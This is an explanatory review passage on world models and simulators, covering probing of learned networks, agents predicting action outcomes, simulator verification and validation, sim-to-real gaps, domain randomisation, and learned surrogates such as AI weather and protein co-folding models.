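However, the probe's scores are hard to interpret. On Othello, a network of the type used for language models scored no higher after learning to predict moves than an untrained one. Yet when both were then trained to report which colour had more discs, the network that had learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. Learning to predict moves had taught the network something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

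### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. Instead of giving the network positions as ordinary numbers, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code. The codes started out random, so those of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, and the network had to learn from examples which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force that depends on distance. The best linear probe of the trained network recovered the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86.

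They made three changes in a simplified version of the problem. First, they gave the network the coordinates as continuous numbers. Small errors then built up when the network predicted from its own predictions, and the predicted planets flew off into space or fell into the sun. So they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from such errors.

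The third change was to limit the network to the last two positions. These are enough for a good short-term forecast by Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, but gravity pulls it towards the sun. The two positions give the network everything except the acceleration, which it has to calculate itself.

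The activations of a network given only two past positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When the network was given 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the planet's ellipse was 0.998. It seems to have fitted a curve to the past positions and continued it, as Kepler might have done. Noise in a few positions affects a fitted curve less, so the network with the longer history also made more accurate long-range forecasts, and choosing between the two by forecast error would favor the one that hadn't learned the force.

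Liu and colleagues show that the earlier failure wasn't inevitable, but their evidence is narrower than the title suggests. It comes from linear probes, which can't show that the network used the force to make its predictions. They didn't repeat the inductive bias probe or the search for a formula. Every orbit in their data had the same sun, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They expect a network that has learned the force to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this, for example by giving a planet a push.

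### Language-model agents and their own actions

All these networks are small by current standards, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. The Othello network has 25 million parameters, and the largest taxi network has 1.5 billion. Current language models are much bigger and learn from text that includes physics textbooks and travel directions, so their errors may be quite different. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving them a planet's path with 10 of its 450 force values and asking them to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and they tested only five solar systems.

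*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests language models more directly on the effects of actions. Alibaba's Qwen team collected 2,170 cases from real sessions in which AI agents ran commands, edited code, searched the web or operated a phone. A model receives the history and the agent's latest action, and must predict what the computer will return. Another model compares the prediction with the actual output and rates it on five qualities, and these ratings are combined into a score out of 100.

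The highest average score was 58.7, for a model that the Qwen team had trained specially for the task. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. The models did best on format and consistency and worst on factual accuracy, so a typical prediction looked like real output but contained false details. Scores were lowest on web searches, where the best was 37.8. Search results depend on the current contents of the web, which are hidden from the model, so the low scores don't necessarily show a failure to understand what a search does. The best score on software tasks, where the history usually contains more of the information needed for the prediction, was 68.5.

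Better predictions don't always lead to better actions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a small language model with 7 billion parameters to carry out chores in a text-based household, such as heating an apple. One version earned rewards for predicting the true result of each action. Another earned them for predicting a result taken from some unrelated moment. A third received its rewards by coin flip. These are the results when the prompt listed the permitted actions:

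| Training reward | Correct predictions (%) | Chores completed on a single attempt (%) | Chores completed at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True results | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched results | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

The version trained on mismatched results made much worse predictions than the untrained version, but still completed three times as many chores on a single attempt. When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the version trained on true results did worse than the other two trained versions. Che and colleagues found that all the trained versions compared possible actions more often and repeated themselves less. These changes, rather than better knowledge of the household, explain some of the improvement.

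In one episode, the version trained on mismatched results was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It falsely predicted that the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside, but tried it anyway and succeeded. Ignoring a prediction of failure is harmless in a game where a failed action only uses up one turn, but it could be dangerous in a chemical plant.

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) draws a similar lesson for training. It had agents state what they understood and what they were unsure of, and built the training targets from those statements. Agents trained this way consistently outperformed those trained to predict the next observation, though all the agents came from one model family.

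An agent may also fail to benefit from a separate world model that it can consult. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents seldom ran the simulations they had available. When they did, they often set the simulations up badly, misread the results or failed to use them in their plans.

Agents can also simulate the results of an action themselves. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), another study in a simulated household, found that much of the benefit came from restating what the agent already knew when it made its choice. Notes recalling the history, which took less compute, could provide part of this benefit. The simulations could be too optimistic, so an agent that relied on them might attempt an action whose conditions weren't met. The paper recommends checking first with the environment or a stronger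 model.

However, checking can itself have side effects. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) introduces a benchmark with "trap reads", in which reading information can permanently prevent the agent from making a change it needs to make. To avoid the trap, an agent has to predict the effect of a read before making it. Earlier tests of side effects had treated unnecessary reading as wasted effort at worst.

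## Simulators written by people

People write the rules of a simulator, so anyone who has the program can read its assumptions, whereas researchers had to use tests to work out the rules that the Othello and taxi networks followed. Being able to read the rules makes errors easier to look for, but a readable rule can be just as false as a learned one.

### Building a simulator

Suppose the pump feeds a U-shaped pipe. When the pump stops, the water sloshes back and forth between the two arms, and an engineer wants to know how high it will rise.

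The engineer first chooses the variables: the height x of the water in one arm above its resting level, and its speed v. Next come the dynamics. The height changes at the rate v, and gravity changes the speed at the rate −(2g/L)x, where g is the strength of gravity and L the length of water in the pipe. A computer can't follow a continuous motion, so the engineer *discretises* it, which means cutting time into steps of length h:

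new x = x + h × v

new v = v − h × (2g/L) × x

Then the engineer sets the parameters. Here g is 9.81 and L, the length of the water, is 19.62 metres, so 2g/L is exactly 1. Finally, the program runs from a starting state, in this case with the water 10 centimetres high and at rest.

These equations leave out friction, so the water should keep returning to a height of 10 centimetres. But in the program, the water's energy grows by a factor of 1 + h² at every step. Each step follows a straight line where the true motion curves, so it ends slightly too far out.

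| Time step (seconds) | Steps in 100 seconds | Height of the swing after 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 14.5 m |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 16.5 cm |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10.5 cm |

The equations and parameters are the same in all three rows. An easy repair is to use the new x instead of the old one in the second rule. Even with the coarsest step, the energy then stays within about 5 per cent of the right value for as long as the program runs.

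Errors enter at the other stages too. If the engineer measures the water's length as 2 per cent too long, each simulated swing will take 1 per cent too long. After 50 swings, or about five minutes, the program will put the water at the top of the arm when it should be at the bottom. Leaving out friction is a different kind of error, because no choice of L or h will bring the simulated water to rest. *Physical AI* traces errors in a simulator's dynamics to the same two sources, wrong parameters and missing mechanisms. To find them, it recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses.

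The choice of variables also limits what the simulator can predict. Linial and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator that models how pedestrians move but omits the faces and gestures that show who is about to cross. The simulated actions may also differ from the real ones. Such a simulator might allow only "move left a lane", "move right a lane" and "stay", while a real car needs a steering angle and a torque. The starting state can be wrong too, as with the stuck gauge.

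### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines *verification* as determining whether a program correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model. One part, code verification, checks that the program carries out the intended method, and the sloshing program passes. The other part, solution verification, checks how accurately that method solves the equations, and with a step of 0.1 seconds the program fails badly. The engineer could discover this without measuring the pipe, by shortening the step and seeing the answer change.

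*Validation* means determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". With a tiny time step, the frictionless program would pass verification. It might also be valid for predicting the height of the first swing, but would be useless for predicting when the water comes to rest.

*Uncertainty quantification* means working out how uncertain a prediction is and how much each source contributes. Suppose the pump's gauge is accurate to within 2 litres per minute, and nobody knows whether the filter is clogged. If the gauge reads 50, an extra 200 rpm could give anything from 53 (a true flow of 48 and a clogged filter) to 62 (a true flow of 52 and a clean one). The filter accounts for 5 of those 9 litres and the gauge for 4, so inspecting the filter would narrow the range slightly more than a perfect gauge would. The calculation covers only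 the uncertainties someone thought to include, so this one leaves out the possibility of a leak.

A *digital twin* is a model of one particular physical thing, and it uses data from that thing to predict its behaviour and inform decisions about it. An ordinary simulator might describe every pump of one type, while a twin describes a single pump in its present condition. The term emerged at NASA around 2010.

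Updating a twin can spread errors as well as remove them. If the gauge sticks at 50 while the controller adds 200 rpm, the update could change the twin's rule so that extra speed no longer adds any flow. The stuck gauge would then make both the twin's rule and its starting figure wrong, whereas in an ordinary simulator it would affect only the starting figure. The National Academies note that the distinction between a model's parameters and its state can blur, and that a twin may need continual validation because the physical thing, the sensors and the model all change. Their full report, *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), lists checking a twin's predictions outside the conditions it has data for as a problem that still needs research.

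### Can anyone show that a simulator is true?

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of establishing truth, which is much stronger than checking that a program solves its equations. They were writing about models that agencies used to judge, among other things, whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe.

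Only a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, can be verified in this sense, because nothing outside it can affect the result. Their example of an open system is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person goes out because their mother has died. The statement was incomplete rather than false. Groundwater models are open in several ways. For instance, geologists measure how easily water passes through rock at small spots, but the model needs a figure for blocks of rock that may be kilometres across.

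If a prediction fails, something in the model is wrong, but it may be impossible to tell what. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out, as they did for the pump with a stuck gauge and a clogged filter. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it is raining because the person is at home revising the paper.

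Oreskes and colleagues also object to a common test in which modellers adjust a model to fit one part of their data and then compare it with the rest. The model usually fits the rest poorly, so the modellers adjust it again, and the test becomes part of the fitting. The paper cites a review of five studies that checked the forecasts of groundwater models years later. None of the forecasts was accurate, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in conditions. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for exploring "what if" questions and deciding what to measure next.

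Modellers reply that they never meant validation to establish truth. Rykiel (1996) argues in *Testing ecological models* that validation shows a model is acceptable for its intended use. Before testing the model, the modeller must state its purpose, the standard of performance it must meet and the conditions it is meant for. The pump rule could be valid for predicting flow to within 3 litres between 1,000 and 2,000 rpm with a clean filter. If the filter clogs, the rule needs a new test, but it remains valid for clean filters. Rykiel accepts that good predictions do not prove that a model's mechanisms are right, and cites an earlier argument that the same model can be validated as a predictor and refuted as a theory.

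The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Oreskes and colleagues admit that their logic applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it gives no special reason to distrust simulators. It also doesn't show that any model is false, since a model can be true even if nobody can prove it. Rykiel's standard works well for a pump, because the engineer can test the rule tomorrow under the conditions where the controller will use it. It works much less well for a waste store that must stay sealed for thousands of years, because nobody can test a model under those conditions. Oreskes and colleagues add that "adequate" for Yucca Mountain meant complying with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations were adequate.

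### More detail is not always better

A model that only has to suit a purpose may not need much detail. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested this with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which had to cross an office lobby full of furniture using a depth camera. They trained its navigation policy in two kinds of simulator. The detailed kind calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The crude kind ignored forces and, once a second, moved the robot to wherever its commanded speed would take it, unless something was in the way.

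Policies trained in the crude simulator reached the goal in all 15 real runs, while policies trained in two detailed simulators succeeded in 40 per cent and about two-thirds of theirs. Part of the crude simulator's advantage came from its speed rather than its accuracy, because running faster gave its policies more practice. In a comparison using another robot, they got ten times as much experience in less than half the training time.

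But the detailed simulators were also wrong, because the simulated robot could become unstable at high speeds and the real one did not. Policies trained in them therefore learned to move slowly and often got stuck near obstacles. Truong and colleagues say that the crude simulator has lower fidelity, meaning that it models less of the physics. If fidelity means how closely a model's predictions match the real system within its scope, the crude one may well have had more. It predicted only where the robot would be a second later, and Spot's built-in controller moved the legs. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this approach would not work for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers, where the contact forces determine the outcome.

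A simulator can render every scratch on a table and still have the wrong friction. But appearance matters when a policy acts on camera images. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared simulated and real success rates after removing one part of a simulator's tuning at a time. For pushing a block, the correlation was 0.91 without physics tuning but only 0.53 without colour matching. Physics mattered more for packing a toy, where the correlation was 0.69 without physics tuning and 0.81 without colour matching.

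### The gap between simulation and reality

The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways it can mislead people who test self-driving systems. If the simulator is less demanding than reality, testers gain false confidence because failures that would happen on the road do not appear. Faults in the simulator itself cause false alarms, and engineers waste time on problems the real car does not have.

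Their review covers 235 studies that measured this gap or tried to reduce it. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: how well the sensor data matched, how the driving system behaved, how the vehicle moved, and whether the outcome was safe. Showing that simulated camera images have become more realistic does not show that the car will brake in the same situations in simulation and on the road.

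Robotics has more direct comparisons between simulation and reality. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a digital twin of a cheap robot arm and gave it household tasks such as putting objects in a bin. Five control systems, none trained on real data from that set-up, attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm.

| System | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the real arm (%) |
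|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent that hands grasping to Galaxea 0.5 | 84 | 64 |
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 67 | 53 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56 | 24 |
| π0.5 | 49 | 18 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24 | 16 |

The simulator ranked the systems correctly but overestimated how often each one would succeed. Out of 225 pairs of attempts, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. Much of the error on the bin tasks came from one wrong parameter, the bin's weight. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, and the arm kept knocking it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of the nine real ones.

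Simulated success rates are not always an upper limit on real ones, although Hickok's recommendation to treat them as one may be sensible for this simulator. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34 per cent of simulated ones. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that put glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts but never in simulation.

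DREAM and SimFoundry still ranked the policies correctly on these tasks, but other simulators have not. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies. It scored each one by rank correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and real orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. A simulator can also rank policies well under one kind of change and poorly under another. One scored 1 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0 when they changed the lighting and other aspects of the scene's appearance. These figures are rough because, with only five policies, swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the score by 0.1.

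How much this matters depends on the decision. The simulation would lead to the right choice between GR00T and π0.5 for the robot arm. But someone deciding whether GR00T is reliable enough to use at all would expect it to succeed more than half the time, when it actually succeeds about a quarter of the time.

### Training in many simulators at once

Since no single setting of a simulator is exactly right, engineers often train a policy across many. In *domain randomisation*, the program draws new parameters for each training run and looks for the policy π with the best average score:

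maximise E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

Here ξ is one set of parameters, p is the range of settings the engineers chose, and J is the score the policy earns under those settings. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies things like lighting and textures, from dynamics randomisation, which varies things like mass and friction. The engineer might train a controller on thousands of simulated pumps in which an extra 100 rpm adds anywhere from 2 to 6 litres, so that the controller has to cope with all of them.

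*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes how the method produced policies that flew a real drone and manipulated a real Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. For the cube, the ranges widened automatically as the policy improved. But the review also describes a four-legged robot for which varying the dynamics was not enough. The researchers first had to model the robot's motors better, and then randomised only what they were still unsure of.

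*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared randomising a simulator's physical parameters with measuring them. The task was to control a pendulum whose mass and length were unavailable to the training program. The true mass was 2.0 and the true length was 1.5, while an engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Scores closer to zero are better.

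| How they set the training parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Initial guess | −771 |
| Random values from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| Estimate from 10 test runs | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 test runs | −337 |

The random range included the true pendulum, but it did no better than the wrong guess, within the margin of error. Rizvi and Tomar suggest that a single policy for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each of them. Once they had measurements, varying the parameters by up to 50 per cent around the estimate worsened the score by 165 to 198 points. Randomising without measurements did help in another test, where the initial guess was much further off.

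This was an easy case for measurement, because the "real" pendulum was a simulation that obeyed the same equations. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more valuable when the simulator lacks some mechanism, such as friction or a delay, that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Even then, according to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), the real system may fall outside the chosen ranges, and very broad ranges can make a policy too cautious.

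Randomizing a simulator's parameters can make up for a missing mechanism only if it has similar effects to that mechanism. Suppose the pump simulator has no filter. The range of 2 to 6 litres still covers a clogged filter, which lets through an extra 2.5 litres for every 100 rpm, so the controller will be prepared for one. But if the real filter clogs faster the harder the pump runs, the controller won't learn to slow down, because running at full speed all day has no lasting effect on any simulated pump.

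## Learned surrogates

An engineer who can't work out how fast a filter clogs can record the pump's behavior for a year and fit a model to the records. A learned surrogate like this can capture a mechanism that nobody wrote down, but only if the records include its effects. It is also harder to inspect than a simulator, because its rules are spread over millions of fitted numbers.

### One learned step, repeated

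A typical surrogate has two parts. An *encoder*, f, turns the observations so far into an internal state z. A learned transition step, M, turns that state and an action a into a prediction of the next state:

z(t) = f(o(1), …, o(t))

ẑ(t+1) = M(z(t), a(t))

Training adjusts the numbers inside both parts to reduce a *loss*, usually the average squared difference between the predicted next state and the one that followed in the records:

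loss = average of (ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1))²

On its own, this loss has a useless solution. An encoder that turns every observation into a row of zeros makes the next state perfectly predictable. Designers therefore add another target, such as reconstructing the observation or predicting a reward.

To forecast further ahead, a program feeds M's output back into M. With a one-minute step, forecasting an hour ahead takes 60 applications of M, and errors can build up.

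FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, works like this but has no action input. Its state consists of 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid, and each step covers six hours, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained copies of it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They had to add random noise to the inputs during training to keep the forecasts stable. Once trained, AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

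Most AI weather models start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state made by a physics-based system, which combines readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. The representation and the world model therefore come from different programs.

A weather model needs no action input because people's decisions don't affect the storm. A city gets the same wind whether or not it evacuates, so an observational forecast is enough to predict what will happen to people who stay.

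### What a low average error leaves out

Suppose the pump's filter is clogged in 1 per cent of the records. One surrogate is off by 0.2 litres when the filter is clean and by 5 litres when it is clogged, so its average error is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 5, or about 0.25 litres. A second surrogate is off by 0.3 litres in both conditions. The first has the lower average error, but when the filter is clogged its error is almost 17 times that of the second.

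If the records contain no clogged filters, the average gives no information about them, and the same is true of untried actions. Two surrogates that make the same predictions at every speed the operators used will get the same score on every record, including any the engineer held back for testing, however much their predictions differ at higher speeds.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the data

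Sun and colleagues created this situation on purpose. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared five sets of training data:

- all the data from 1979 to 2015;
- the same data without any moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed most cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
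- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones left in;
- two sets without strong cyclones in just the Western Pacific or just the North Atlantic.

They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each set and tested them on 20 later cyclones whose pressure fell below 970, roughly Category 5.

The copies trained on all the data forecast the storms' growth fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. Removing data at random made little difference. The copies trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When they started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

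The usual scores didn't reveal the problem either, because the copies trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

Their training data did include storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help, since such storms get their energy differently and have a different relationship between wind and pressure. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. Copies whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean forecast that all the test storms in that ocean would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. A surrogate's scope is therefore hard to judge from the range of any single variable. It seems to depend on whether the training data include events that work in the same way.

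Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law that relates a cyclone's winds to its pressure. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. A surrogate can therefore forecast a storm's strength fairly well while getting the physics wrong. Enforcing this law might also not have fixed the copies that failed.

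They expect newer models to have the same limit, because these also learn to map one state of the atmosphere to the next. But they tested only FourCastNet, since each copy took about a week to train.

### AI weather forecasts in 2026

An assessment by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in April 2026 seemed to confirm the worry. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), Zhang's team compared three AI models with a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and found that the AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records were broken, and by how much.

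Much of that result may come from the training loss. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that tomorrow will reach 30 °C and a 10 per cent chance that it will reach 40 °C. The average, 31, has the lowest expected squared error of any single forecast. That error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9, compared with 10 for a forecast of 30 and 90 for a forecast of 40. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore forecast 31, which is 9 degrees too low on the days that reach 40. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible future instead of the average, so it sometimes reaches 40.

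*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way to try to remove this difference. It found that, after recalibration, AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The last column of the table uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happens, 0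 if it doesn't).

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble (%) | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45 | – |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16 | 14 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21 | 21 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17 | 24 |

This is good evidence that a surrogate can beat a model built from physical equations, even on unusual events, but it doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the entire tropics. WeatherNext 2 also trained on data up to 2021, so some of the 1979–2017 records may already have been broken during its training period. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

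The result also depends on what counts as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against the estimates from which ECMWF starts its own forecasts. Those estimates contained 795,818 record temperatures for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models lost much of their lead, and sometimes fell behind, when they were checked against ERA5 instead. They were ahead again when checked against 5,778 weather stations, with a Brier score for records 7 to 19 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's.

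Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on records set in 2022 and found that their advantage for heat grew as the records became more extreme. But a model can also improve its score by giving fewer false alarms. For forecasts two days ahead, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from cases where no record occurred. In the 28 most extreme cases where a record did occur, its forecasts were 17.9 per cent worse than the physics-based ones. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but a city preparing for unprecedented heat also needs to know how accurate the model is when such heat occurs. The results for wind were mixed.

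AI models have become particularly good at predicting where cyclones will go. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 predicted locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. However, it underestimated peak winds, while the ensemble's forecasts stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. An emergency planner might reasonably use the AI model to decide where to evacuate and the physics-based ensemble to judge how strong the shelters must be.

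The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that the model's track forecasts had so far been more accurate that year than the center's own. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would reach the western Florida Panhandle in October 2026, when conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana.

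ECMWF runs an AI system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model. ECMWF (2026) reports that the version launched in May forecasts waves and snow cover better than the physics-based model. But a surrogate can become less accurate when its inputs improve. ECMWF upgraded the physics-based model at the same time, partly to represent snow on sea ice better, and this changed the estimates of current weather from which AIFS starts. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that the change made the existing AIFS perform worse, so they retrained it with five months of data from the new system. Even then, its error for Arctic temperatures near the ground was up to 30 per cent higher than before the upgrade, although the decline was less evident when they used direct observations. A pump controller could also perform worse if an engineer replaced the gauge used in training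 with a more accurate one that gave different readings.

### Molecules that stay in a ruined binding site

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein, called its binding site. A *co-folding model* predicts the shape of the protein and the position of the attached molecule together. It has no time steps, but it serves as a world model when a chemist uses it to decide which molecule to make.

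These models can be much more accurate than programs based on physics. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3, when given the binding site, placed over 93 per cent of molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, about the width of an atom. AutoDock Vina, a widely used physics-based program, placed about 60 per cent that accurately.

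Masters and colleagues tested whether the models get these answers from the forces between atoms. They took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed every amino acid in contact with the ATP. In one version, they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what had held the ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulk should have filled the pocket and pushed the ATP out. In a third, they replaced each amino acid with one that had very different properties.

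All four models tested kept the ATP in the same position in the glycine version. In the phenylalanine version, two of them left it entirely inside the pocket, and some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The original protein was in the models' training data, but three of the four made the same mistake with a protein that wasn't.

The researchers then altered 285 complexes in these three ways and ran them through AlphaFold 3. Of the molecules it had placed correctly in the intact protein, more than half stayed in the same position after each kind of damage. Its confidence score was little help in identifying these cases. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed 78 per cent of the molecules in their original position when the site was intact, and 42 to 52 per cent when the site was damaged.

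The models were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues added small chemical groups to a sugar so that it no longer fitted its pocket, one model moved the sugar out after the first addition, and two others did so gradually. The researchers also judged the right answer by chemical reasoning, which is strong evidence for such drastic changes but is not a laboratory measurement.

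This is probably because related proteins tend to bind the same molecules in the same places, so a model can get the position right by recognising the protein's overall pattern. That works for natural proteins, but it may mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding, because such an intervention may change the binding without changing the pattern.

### Videos that respond to an action

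Video models predict what a camera will record next, and some also take an action as input. These models can produce realistic videos that show the wrong effect of the action. Suppose a camera films the pump's control panel, and an operator turns the speed dial in only 2 of every 100 clips. A model whose predictions don't depend on the dial could still predict the other 98 clips perfectly. One common way to test a video model's physics is to give it the start of a real clip, such as a ball rolling off a table, and compare its continuation with what happened. This test can catch errors such as a floating ball, but it can't detect whether the model uses its action input, because the clip contains no actions.

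To check the response to an action, an engineer has to give the model the same opening frames twice, once with the dial turned up and once with it left alone. The two videos should differ in the same way as two runs of the real pump. The engineer has to check which way the needle on the pressure gauge moves, not just that it moves, because a model trained on recordings of the operators at work could learn the same confounded pattern that appears in their logs and generate a realistic video of the needle moving in the wrong direction.

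Wang and colleagues arrange models in three levels that match these tests. A *plausible* model keeps the scene consistent over time, a *controllable* one also predicts the effects of actions correctly, and an *actionable* one measurably improves a decision. The third level doesn't require realistic images. PlaNet, for example, plans with compact internal states and doesn't need to turn each predicted state back into an image.

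Robotics researchers have connected video to action in two ways. Deep Visual Foresight predicts future images for each action a robot might take, so a planner can compare them. UniPi first generates a video of the task being done, then works out which actions would produce it. This depends on the video showing something the robot can do. If the video shows a cup sliding into place in a way that no movement of the arm could cause, the robot's actions will have a different result.

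### World models written as code

Language models can also write a world model as a short program, which people can read and correct like any other simulator. Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas used one to control a search program in *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026). The search starts with a random string of 50 zeros and ones, flips some digits at each step, and keeps the new string if its score is at least as high. The controller chooses how many digits to flip.

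In the hardest test with a known formula, the score for a string of 50 binary digits rises with the number of ones up to 48, drops at 49 and is highest at 50. From 48 ones, the only way to improve is to flip the last two zeros together, and flipping two digits at random has a 1 in 1,225 chance of doing this. Standard adaptive rules flip fewer digits when progress stops, so they ended up flipping one at a time and failed in all 100 runs. A controller that used the program written by the language model succeeded in all 100, and a neural network trained by trial and error succeeded in 58.

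The researchers gave the language model both the mathematical description and a table showing how often each number of flips had improved the score in earlier runs. They included the table because the behaviour near the drop was hard to infer from the description alone. For another problem, which had no usable formula, the program was essentially a copy of such a table. Such a program is readable, but the accuracy of its numbers is limited by the runs they came from.

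*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan et al., 2026) models a simulated coffee shop with code and a diagram of causes and effects. A language model wrote code for the predictable parts, such as payments, and drew the first diagram for the uncertain parts, such as sales. That diagram didn't connect the milk supply to anything. A search through the shop's data then added missing links, including one the written description hadn't stated, that satisfied customers bring in more customers the same day. The search also added a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk.

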